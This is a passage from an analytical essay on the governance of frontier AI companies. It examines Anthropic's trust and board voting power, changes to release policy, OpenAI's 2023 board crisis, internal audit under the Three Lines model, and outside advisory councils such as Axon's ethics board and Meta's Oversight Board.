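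The prospectus's front page supports part of Mowshowitz's reading. It states that the founders have a majority of general votes, that employees vote on "certain limited matters", and that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, but the page does not name the matters employees vote on or describe a joint vote that could override the trust. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties, but does not identify them. That is compatible with Mowshowitz's account, which is plausible but unconfirmed on this evidence.

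If he is right, the argument from anticipation also applies to the trustees. Before removing a director, they would have to consider what the founders and employees would tolerate, just as a director has to consider what the trustees would tolerate. Employees would then have the deciding vote. The link with charitable pledges might give more votes to staff who care about the mission, but those staff also work for the founders.

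Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone else. Directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to the Reuters report. Those provisions are a weak substitute for the trust because they leave directors wide discretion.

### Four votes on a seven-seat board

The trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes determine who fills the other three seats. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes Anthropic's announcement of 14 April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

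Four is the smallest majority of seven. The table assumes that a simple majority of the directors present decides, that the three directors elected by the founders favour a launch, and that the launch goes ahead unless the board stops it.

| The trust's four directors | Votes to stop | Votes to launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All oppose the launch | 4 | 3 | The board stops it |
| One misses the meeting | 3 | 3 | The launch goes ahead |
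| One sides with management | 3 | 4 | The launch goes ahead |
| Two side with management | 2 | 5 | The launch goes ahead |

The trust therefore needs all the directors it appoints to agree, while management needs only to persuade one of them or keep the decision away from the board. The trustees can replace directors who side with management, but they must replace all of them to win the next vote by four to three.

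The trust may not fully control even four seats. Mowshowitz calls one of them "trickier" than the others. If the trust needed someone else's agreement to fill or empty that seat, it would fully control only three votes, no more than the founders have. It could still deny the founders a majority, but it could not be sure of stopping a launch.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because its authority extends only to the composition of the board. Its four directors could dismiss him if they all agreed. But Amodei is also a director, presumably in one of the seats that the founders control, so he could lose his job as chief executive, stay on the board and help choose his successor.

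### Who decides on a release

None of this ensures that a launch decision goes to the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for release decisions to go to the directors. A board can always take over a decision, but its members first have to know about it and want to make it.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has left the first judgement to executives. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, also approved training and deployment decisions. Sam McCandlish and later Jared Kaplan held this post. Both are co-founders, so the people who judged the safeguards belonged to the group of seven that now controls the Class F share.

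Version 2.2 required the two executives to send their decision and the reports behind it to the board and the trust before they went ahead with a release. The trustees had no right to approve or refuse the release. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust. The trust was therefore a well-informed adviser on releases, and had to work through the directors to do more.

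The trust has another right to information, but it may not help with a model release. In the original design, the trustees received advance notice of certain "key actions by the board" that could materially affect the business. If executives approve a launch under their own authority, the board takes no action, so nothing triggers the notice. The right would be more useful for a merger or a change in the company's structure.

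The trustees' power to appoint directors can stop a release quickly only if the directors they have already chosen share their view. Suppose Anthropic's executives approve a model on Monday for release the following Monday and send their reports to the trustees, as the 2025 policy required. The trustees think the tests are inadequate and ask their four directors to call a board meeting. If all four agree with the trustees, the board can halt the launch within a day or two. If two disagree, the trustees have a week to find two replacements willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, study the evidence and vote against its management.

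This makes the choice of directors before a dispute much more important than the power to remove them during one. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust chooses directors mainly with AI risk in mind. He thinks it still looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety. The known backgrounds of Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar are consistent with this, although they can still choose directors who know more about AI safety than they do.

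Reuters reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump. The committee could follow releases more closely than the full board, but Reuters describes no power to block a release. Even if the committee had that power, one absence or disagreement would prevent it from ordering a halt, because under Delaware's default rules a committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree.

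### What the February 2026 rewrite left to enforce

Directors can enforce a clear rule more easily than a general promise to be careful. The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came close to such a rule. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes its statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models become more capable faster than its safeguards improve. Employees told one longtime critic of the company that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses.

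Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, loosened those constraints. Anthropic would no longer halt work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released one that was comparable or better, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. The new version relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models.

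The trust's directors can still enforce much of this. They can insist that the reports appear on time, ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions and find out why planned work is late. Executives would have to claim that a competitor has caught up before relying on the exception, and the directors can question that claim. But if it is true, the directors cannot use the old promise to demand a pause. They would have to argue that a pause is wise, and the board could lawfully disagree.

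A serious argument supports the change. Fried and Reiter point out that safeguards at one or two companies may do society little good if rivals take up the projects they abandon. A company that always stops may also lose its influence over how the technology develops. But the exception is most likely to apply when several companies are racing, which is also when commercial pressure is strongest.

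Supporters of appointment power could say that the rewrite makes the trust more important. When a policy leaves more to judgement, the result depends more on who is judging, and the trust chooses most of the directors. The timing gives this argument limited support. The rewrite took effect seven weeks before Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had a majority, so it does not show what such a board would accept. But that majority has since been free to propose a stricter policy, and the trustees have been free to look for directors who would.

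### Removal in practice: OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known test of removal power at a frontier developer was at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board then controlled the business. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

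The directors had all the legal authority they needed. No shareholder could vote them out, because they chose their own successors, and the dismissal took effect at once. This put them in a stronger position than Anthropic's trustees, who have to act through other people and may be overridden. They lost because employees made a credible threat to move to Microsoft together, as Fried and Reiter recount, and without its staff the company would have been worth very little.

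Fried and Reiter believe that the directors acted at least partly because they thought OpenAI's safety mission required it. According to Stokel-Walker, a later independent review instead attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about AI safety. These explanations partly overlap, since a board that depends on its chief executive for information about risks has reason to worry if it stops believing him. But the review makes it hard to treat the episode as a fight over a dangerous product. The episode tested whether a board could make a dismissal last, and left open whether staff would have supported the directors in stopping a particular model.

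The practical limits would be at least as strong at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020, so a threat to leave together again would be credible. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders would still control general shareholder votes and three board seats. Anthropic's employees would also have a formal vote on some matters, which OpenAI's employees did not.

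The trust also has some advantages that OpenAI's directors lacked. Investors bought Anthropic's shares after reading warnings that its leaders might delay or abandon profitable projects for its public purpose. Many employees may have joined because of that purpose. They might support directors who explained that a specific model was dangerous, whereas OpenAI's board gave its staff only a short statement about candour. Employees would also find a one-month delay with published reasons far easier to accept than the sudden loss of their chief executive.

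## Independent checking: the Three Lines model and internal audit

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they complained that he had not been candid with them. Fair or not, the complaint points to a weakness that safety committees and trusts share. They need to know what is happening to use their powers well, but directors learn most of what they know about an AI model from the managers they supervise.

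Halden AI, the invented company whose safety committee must consent to every public release, could easily run into this problem. Suppose the committee reads in a report that a new model solved 6 of 40 hacking tasks, below the company's threshold of 10. The figure is accurate, but the report omits that the testers were short of time and switched off the software tools that customers will have. The three members ask sensible questions, get honest answers and consent. A stronger veto would not have helped, because the members knew of no reason to use the one they had.

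This can happen without anyone lying. Executives decide what goes into a short report for a busy committee, and people who hope to launch will tend to see the reassuring results as the relevant ones. Committee members can ask for more, but only about gaps they already suspect. Delaware law gives them little reason to investigate further, since it protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. After enough launches, the committee may approve whatever management shows it, and outsiders could not easily tell it apart from a committee that approves only safe models.

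People who reason this way conclude that oversight rests on assurance, the independent checking of risk controls. They accept that a board also needs the power to act, but they think it will rarely use that power well unless someone who does not answer to management can report what management left out. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) argues that part-time directors need an "independent ally" inside the company. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association whose members do this checking for a living, asks how a board could otherwise know what is really happening. The IIA has an interest in the answer, but the argument does not depend on its authority.

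### Who reports to whom

The IIA published its Three Lines model in July 2020. The model has a governing body at the top, which in a company is the board. The board answers to shareholders and other stakeholders. It decides how much risk the company will accept, gives management the money and authority to pursue the company's goals, and sets up an internal audit function.

Management covers the first two lines. People in first-line roles make and deliver the product and are responsible for managing its risks. People in second-line roles help them manage those risks, and also monitor the results and challenge poor practice. A chief risk officer often leads this second-line work and may report directly to the board as well as to the chief executive, as the law requires at some financial institutions. Even then, the IIA considers second-line staff "never fully independent from management", because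 their advice and challenge are part of how management makes decisions.

Internal audit is the third line, and it is outside management. Its staff examine whether the company's governance and risk controls are adequate and work in practice, and they report their findings to both management and the board. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, who leads the function, and can meet her without managers present. It also approves the audit plan and resources. Auditors are entitled to access any people, records and data they need.

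To keep this independence, internal auditors make no management decisions and give no assurance on any activity they run or have recently run. If the board wants such an activity checked, a qualified outsider has to do it.

All the roles in the three lines operate at the same time, although the numbering can suggest that a risky product must pass through the lines in turn. The lines describe jobs rather than departments, and one team or even one person can hold both first-line and second-line roles.

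### What changed from the "three lines of defense"

The idea is older than the IIA's version. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a blog post by a seller of risk software, Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used "three lines of defence". The approach became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The IIA adopted it in 2013. Its paper *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* presented the approach as a way to end confusion between risk and control groups, which might otherwise argue about whose job a task was.

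In the 2013 version, operating managers controlled risks, risk and compliance departments oversaw them, and auditors provided independent assurance. The 2020 update dropped the word "defense" because, the IIA (2020) explained, risk decisions are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. It also placed the first two lines together inside management. Gerry Zack, in *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, welcomed the IIA's admission that the boundaries between the lines can blur.

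This flexibility suits a young AI company that has no risk department. It also lets a company say it follows the model even when the same people build the safeguards and challenge them.

The IIA replaced the 2020 paper on 8 July 2026 with a Statement of Position addressed mainly to boards. Doug Mims (2026) writes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the model keeps its core structure, and internal auditors still have no decision-making authority. Protecht also finds no material change, so the 2020 outline remains a fair guide.

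### One release under the model

In 2023, Schuett found no concrete proposal for applying the model to AI companies, so he drew up a sample organisation chart. The table below uses his chart to assign the work on one release.

| Task | Who does it | Line | What reaches the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the dangerous-capability tests and build the safeguards | Research and product teams, under the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer | First | Management's account of the results and the overall risk |
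| Challenge the tests and safeguards | Risk team under the chief risk officer, with legal and compliance staff | Second | The chief risk officer's report to the risk committee |
| Audit the testing, the challenge and the way executives decide | Internal auditors under the chief audit executive | Third | Audit findings, sent to the audit committee |
| Decide whether to launch | Executives, within the authority the board has given them | First | A request for consent, if the company's rules require one |

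At Halden, the research teams would report the score of 6 out of 40. The risk team should ask whether the testers used the tools that customers will have, and press for new tests if they didn't. The auditors would read the test logs, interview the testers and compare what they did with the company's written procedure. If the procedure required those tools and the testers hadn't used them, the auditors would tell the audit committee. The board would then have a second account of the test from people the chief executive cannot fire.

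The auditors would probably not do all this for each launch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample audit plan that allots 100 days of work to a company's hacking evaluations, another 100 to the filters that block harmful answers, and 80 to incident response. Five auditors would need four working weeks for the hacking evaluations alone. Gomez and colleagues also report that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. Internal auditors would therefore spend most of their time on the procedures that every release uses, and fixing a fault they found in March might protect the public from a model released in June.

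### Schuett's proposal for AI companies

Schuett wants one senior executive to carry the final responsibility for risk in research or product development, because splitting it between several people weakens it. The chief risk officer would be accountable for the risk-management process and report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Reporting to the committee matters because the chief executive is also in charge of the people whose work the risk officer challenges.

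Large technology companies already had internal auditors in 2023, but the auditors often neglected AI's risks to society, so he suggests that these companies "bring AI to internal audit". Smaller research companies usually had no auditors and would need to hire some, or at least give one person the job. He also advises companies not to assign second-line work to their existing safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see risk management as their responsibility.

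Schuett expects the Three Lines model to have three benefits. It should expose dangers that nobody covers, for instance because two teams each assume the other is dealing with them. It should reveal practices that seem sound but fail in use. And it should give the board information that has not passed through the executives.

A company might object that gaps in responsibility are rare or minor. Schuett responds by pointing to a public database of AI incidents, some of them severe, but admits that no public data connects those incidents to such gaps. A company could also argue that it already takes the most care when the stakes are highest. Schuett doubts that this is enough, and cites Anthropic's own account of its difficulties in evaluating its models.

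A more serious objection is that outside auditors could inform the board just as well. Schuett replies that they may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and that their audits usually cover a single point in time. He would use them in addition to internal auditors. His reply is somewhat persuasive, but it supports internal audit only if the company gives its own auditors the access it denies to outsiders.

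### What auditors would examine, and how

Gomez and colleagues build on the case for internal audit by working out how a frontier developer could set it up. They divide audits into three layers. Audits of the AI model would check whether capability tests and safeguards are reliable. Audits of the surrounding systems would cover areas such as access to unreleased models, monitoring and protection against theft. Audits of governance would check whether the right people make decisions with the right information, and whether the company follows its safety framework.

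Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, interfere most with launches and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last longer, but they can mislead, because a company's procedures can look sound while its technical controls fail. Gomez and colleagues mention the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known security flaws unpatched. Attackers exploited them in 2017.

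Next a company has to decide who will do the auditing. Each choice gives up something:

| Auditors | Skill | Access and secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employees | Strong on AI, but the company may have to learn how to audit | Full access is easiest, and secrets stay inside | The board can protect them, but outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
| Employees working with outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with specialist skills | Employees can keep the most sensitive material to themselves | Outsiders add credibility if the company defines each side's role clearly |
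| An outside firm | Experienced in auditing, but knows less about the company and its technology | The company must share secrets or restrict the audit | Looks most independent, unless the firm also sells the company other services |

Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists as needed. The arrangement can change over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 but did most of it with its own staff by 2024. Commitment 8 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance but lets them choose how to staff it.

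The hardest trade-off is between giving auditors access and keeping company information secret. An auditor who reads only policies and organisation charts can judge what a company intends to do. With technical documents, she can also judge whether its safeguards are well designed, but she needs interviews, incident records and often access to the systems themselves to find out whether the safeguards work. Audits at Boeing, maker of the 737 MAX, found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures, which reading the procedures alone would not have revealed.

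At an AI developer, however, the most revealing material is also the most dangerous if stolen. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and limits on what each auditor can see and for how long. They cite OpenAI, which gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, temporary, restricted access to the internal reasoning of two models. If a company refuses even restricted access, its auditors should say that they can offer only limited assurance, so that the board at least knows how little they were able to check.

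Deciding how often to audit involves a similar compromise. Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. That may be enough for an AI developer's governance, but it is probably too infrequent for its capability tests. More frequent audits, however, take safety staff away from safety work. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the yearly audits, adding six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or sudden change, and automating some checks.

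### Where the lines can mislead

Under the Three Lines model, second-line staff can challenge a decision but can't veto it unless the company gives them that power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does second-line work when it reviews a model's test results. Leadership can launch the model without the group's agreement, although on an organization chart the group would appear to stand between the researchers and the public.

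People can also mistake a good audit for approval of a product. Suppose Halden's auditors confirm that staff ran every test correctly, that the risk team objected to the launch, and that the chief executive read the objection before overruling it. If Halden's rules let her do that, the auditors would report no problems, even though the model could still be dangerous. If the auditors instead found that the tests were worthless, the launch would still go ahead unless the board or an executive stopped it. Giving auditors a veto would solve that problem, but they could not then give independent assurance on decisions they had helped to make.

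The first and second lines are hardest to tell apart when a safety team designs safeguards (first-line work) and then judges whether they are good enough (second-line work). OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both mixed roles in a similar way.

The IIA allows companies to blend these roles, which can make sense because the people who built a safeguard often understand its weaknesses best, and a small company may have nobody else who can judge it. But if the builders and the safety team are the same people, a board that gets a report from each has only one group's opinion. The board needs to know who wrote each report and whose work they were assessing.

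### The criticisms and the evidence

Critics in finance have raised many of the same problems. Schuett summarises a 2015 paper by Arndorfer and Minto, who found that companies rewarded first-line staff for profit more than for caution. They also found that risk specialists worked too closely with profit-seekers and often lacked the expertise to challenge them, and that internal audit depended on the knowledge of individual auditors. *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade website Risk.net, describes a "gravitational pull" that can turn risk managers into pushovers. The pull may be stronger at an AI developer, where researchers may know far more about a new model than anyone who questions them.

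Critics also complain that the lines create a false sense of security. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, who write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". *Three Lines of Accountability* (2021), by the Australian compliance body ACI, cites the accounting firm Deloitte's finding that overlapping roles had limited the model's effectiveness. It proposes keeping the three lines but renaming them to stress accountability. Others have proposed adding a fourth line for regulators and external auditors, or a fifth. Davies and Zhivitskaya think further lines would make the model too complicated.

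The most damaging criticism is that the model may not give the board better information, which is the main reason to adopt it. Second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them, without realising it. If internal auditors rely on the same documents, all three lines' reports to the board will leave out the same fact. The IIA's answer is that auditors have the right to see everything, but this helps only if they know what to look for. In other industries, people often see internal auditors as arriving too late or siding with management. Schuett attributes this mainly to how companies set up the function and whom they hire, and thinks AI companies should guard against it.

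Defenders of the Three Lines model often blame poor implementation when it fails. *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, reports that people in the industry have at times considered the model badly designed, badly implemented or both. Blaming implementation is reasonable in a particular case, but if defenders do so for every failure and credit the model for every success, no result can count against the model.

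In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, Norman Marks asks what decision by a board or senior managers the 2026 version of the model would change. He thinks it now defines the second line so broadly that much of a company's senior management could fit. His question is fair if a company only relabels its existing teams. But the model could change a decision if it leads the board to start hiring the head of audit and meeting her privately, because someone outside management can then tell the directors about a flawed test before they vote.

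There is very little evidence that the model reduces harm. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it lowers risk to an acceptable level or makes boards better informed. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation used the model, although the figure excludes people who had never heard of it. Organisations may use it out of habit or because of pressure from regulators as much as for its results.

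Studies of internal audit alone are more encouraging, but they measure something narrower. Some link it to better internal controls and to preventing or detecting fraud. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, but this does not show that the risk itself fell. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies linked first-line and second-line practices to better financial performance. None of these studies measured harm to the public. Research on banks' risk managers is also relevant, but it does not test all three lines together.

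Schuett gives some reasons for the lack of evidence. Researchers can't run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, every company applies the model differently, and results from banks might not carry over to AI developers. Research on AI has not yet filled the gap. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, left out monitoring, review and reporting to keep their survey manageable. The case for internal audit at AI developers therefore rests on reasoning about incentives and information, and on experience in industries with very different products.

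Even companies with all three lines often fail to combine what each one finds. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, only 9% of whom reported a mature system for coordinating these checks.

### Internal audit at frontier developers

Schuett's 2023 review of public information suggested that the large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google DeepMind's owner Alphabet, all had internal audit functions. Medium-sized AI companies, among which he counted OpenAI, did not seem to have adopted the Three Lines model and usually had no internal audit team.

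Two years later, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. They described security certificates and outside tests of particular models, and treated internal audit as something developers had yet to set up. On this evidence, no frontier developer has publicly confirmed an internal audit function for catastrophic risk, though a developer could have one it hasn't publicized or could have set one up since.

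Internal auditors are standard at listed companies, so Anthropic's sale of shares to the public makes it more likely that the company has some. But auditors who check revenue figures cannot tell Anthropic's directors whether staff properly tested a model's hacking skills. At OpenAI, an internal auditor with access to the test records and the right to report directly to the Safety and Security Committee could alert it before the launch to a worrying result that management had not passed on.

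## The case for advisory councils

Internal auditors can tell a board that staff ran a test badly, but they are less likely to notice that the company never thought to test something, such as how a chatbot affects a lonely fifteen-year-old. Companies often ask outside experts about such questions, usually only for advice. An advisory council cannot stop a release, but its defenders think it can still change what a company does, and that it is useful partly because it has no veto.

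### What advisers can do without a veto

An advisory seat takes little time and carries no legal duty to put the company's interests first, so companies can recruit people who would never become directors, including people from the groups their products affect. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. Outsiders can help even when a company already has many experts. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September 2026, reports that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. OpenAI asked an outside group for guidance on reviewing such results and announcing them to the field.

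Advisers can also speak more freely than directors whose votes could delay a launch, especially about concerns backed by little evidence. Executives have less reason to hide a half-formed idea from people who cannot block it. Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a Taser-equipped drone before the company announced one, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). A company might not show such a plan to a body with a veto until the work was nearly finished.

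Defenders also argue that an advisory council leaves one person clearly responsible for a launch. If the council has to approve the launch and the product then hurts people, the chief executive can cite that approval in her defence, which she can't do if the council only advised her. This argument depends on somebody being able to hold her to account afterwards, because if the board is passive, nobody checks her decision.

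Advisers have three main ways to press an executive who disagrees with them. They can publish their objection, resign, or insist on an answer if the company has promised one. Publishing and resigning are easier for outside experts, whose main income comes from elsewhere, than for the employees on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

### Data monitoring committees and review boards

Medicine offers a good test of the case for advisory councils because it has long used both advice and vetoes. In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who a placebo. The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, usually keeps its own staff from knowing too. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, reviews the results during the trial, which might otherwise go on giving patients a harmful drug. The committee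 usually only recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides.

Sponsors of clinical trials rarely ignore a monitoring board's recommendation to stop. In 2002 the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative recommended ending a trial of combined hormone therapy in more than 16,000 American women. The number of breast cancers had passed a limit set in advance, and the overall harm outweighed the benefit. The government institute that sponsored the trial stopped it about three years early.

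This deference comes partly from the members' reputations, but also from a charter, written before the trial, that specifies who sits on the committee, when it meets, what data it receives and how it delivers its recommendations.

The trial's designers also set stopping rules in advance. If the committee looked at the results five times and used the ordinary 5% test of statistical significance each time, it would find a difference that wasn't there in about 14% of trials of a useless drug. A common rule, devised by the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, therefore requires much stronger evidence early on. The difference between the two groups must reach about 4.6 standard errors at the first look, 3.2 at the second and 2.0 at the last (a standard error measures how far chance typically moves a result). Committees often stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence, and they use judgement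 as well as the formula. But a sponsor that agreed to the rule before seeing any results will struggle to call it unreasonable later.

The committee's greatest advantage is that only it sees the unblinded data, the results sorted by who received which treatment. The sponsor cannot easily dispute the committee's reading of the data, because it has not seen them and looking could ruin the trial.

The law also gives sponsors a reason to heed safety warnings, since a sponsor that ignored one would later have to explain itself to the regulator that decides whether it can sell the drug.

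In the United States, an institutional review board reviews research on human beings before it begins and can approve a study, require changes or veto it. Under the federal rules, officials at a university or hospital may not approve a study that the board has rejected, though they may reject one it has approved. The board must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. If it rejects a study, it must give the researcher its reasons and a chance to respond.

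Medicine gives weak support to the idea that advice can replace a veto, because the monitoring committee advises on a trial that a review board already had the power to refuse. The medical example does show that people reliably follow advice when the adviser has the best evidence and both sides agreed in advance what evidence would matter.

AI councils have little of this, though some have charters. The closest thing to a stopping rule is the capability threshold in a developer's safety framework, but the company's staff and leaders apply it. No council discussed below saw important test results before management did. A developer could change this by having outside testers send their findings to the council first, although the developer's engineers would still know the model far better than the council would.

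### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. Walker (2019) announced its eight members on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They were to meet four times a year to discuss hard cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. The announcement gave them no right to see particular products or to demand a reply.

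Google closed the council on 4 April, before it could disagree with the company about anything. BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that one member withdrew within a week and that Google employees petitioned against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The presence of a drone company's chief executive also revived worries about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). In a week, the employees had influenced Google more than the council was ever likely to.

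Axon's board is a much better test, because it worked for several years and won some arguments. In its first report, in 2019, the board concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough for police body cameras. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), and the company held off on adding it. Members also said they had persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

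The board could see plans that Axon had not made public, and it could publish reports. It could not require Axon to follow its advice, but Axon had committed to consulting it. The dispute over the drone tested that commitment. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might spare them from firing a gun. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need.

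Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, supported by constant camera surveillance. According to Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*, Axon's AI ethics board had never evaluated this use. Members had pleaded with Axon not to make the announcement. Nine of the 12 resigned on 6 June and explained why in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They accepted that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but they would not accept the company rushing ahead with something so dangerous without the board's evaluation.

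Axon paused the project the same day. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) quotes Smith as regretting that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. The timing suggests that the resignations mattered, but Axon also faced public pressure. EFF (2022), a digital rights group with a staff member on the board, also thanked the many people who had protested on social media.

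The members used up most of their influence by resigning. Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council considers only a limited number of early-stage products each year. The Markup later reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

Facial recognition has also returned. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare passing faces with a list of 6,341 people. The 2019 advice concerned the technology as it then was, so the test does not contradict it, and Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, describes the earlier decision as a pause. But somebody had to decide that the technology was now good enough to test on the public. Barry Friedman, the old board's former chair, could no longer ask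 for the test results. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting.

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its council of outside psychologists, doctors and researchers on 14 October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* counted eight members, while a later copy of the company's announcement lists six. The council meets OpenAI's teams and hears about their current work. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the council's role is to advise, ask questions and help describe healthy uses of AI, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The announcement gives the council no right to see test results, receive a written answer or publish its views.

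OpenAI's advisory council has had some influence over details. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted individual members about parental controls. They helped choose which controls to build first and how to word the message that tells parents their child may be in distress. This work is useful, and a safety committee of directors would probably do it badly.

The council's first public disagreement with OpenAI was over whether to launch a feature. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI told the council in January 2026 that the feature would go ahead. The members unanimously opposed it, with a warning about a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI postponed the launch in early March. Later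 that month, according to Android Authority, it put the feature on hold indefinitely, saying it first wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment.

The council got the outcome it wanted, but it is hard to know how much credit it deserves. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers as one of three sources of pressure. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investors' criticism and resistance inside the company were decisive. The council may have strengthened both, since an employee who objects can point to a unanimous panel of experts. But OpenAI reportedly consulted the panel only after making its decision, and the public learned of the objection from a newspaper.

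### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can make binding rulings only on whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up on Facebook, Instagram or its other platforms. Meta has to carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which the company has promised to answer publicly within 60 days but may refuse.

The board used both powers in a 2023 case. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had posted a video threatening his opponents with violence, and Meta had left it up as newsworthy. The board overruled Meta and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

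The board depends on Meta for much of its information. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. The company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Among other things, the board had wanted to know how the platform's design might have amplified his posts.

Meta's Oversight Board has unusually strong protections for its independence. Meta pays several years of funding in advance into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. But the board's binding power would work poorly for AI releases. It can't stop Meta from launching a product. It usually rules on posts that people have already seen, and a mistake about one post has much smaller effects than a mistake about a model.

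### Should a council's decisions bind?

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier say they believe a board that can make binding decisions would probably reduce risk more than one that only advises, and would be a more credible commitment. But they expect many companies to refuse to create a binding board. When they wrote in April 2023, Meta's was the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions.

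A company can most easily make a board's decisions binding if the board is a separate legal entity and the two sign a contract. If the company ignores a decision, the board can sue for breach, though the company would at most be liable under the contract. An internal board made up of employees can hardly bind the company, because management or the directors can dissolve it. Its advantage is that its members know whom to ask and how the company works.

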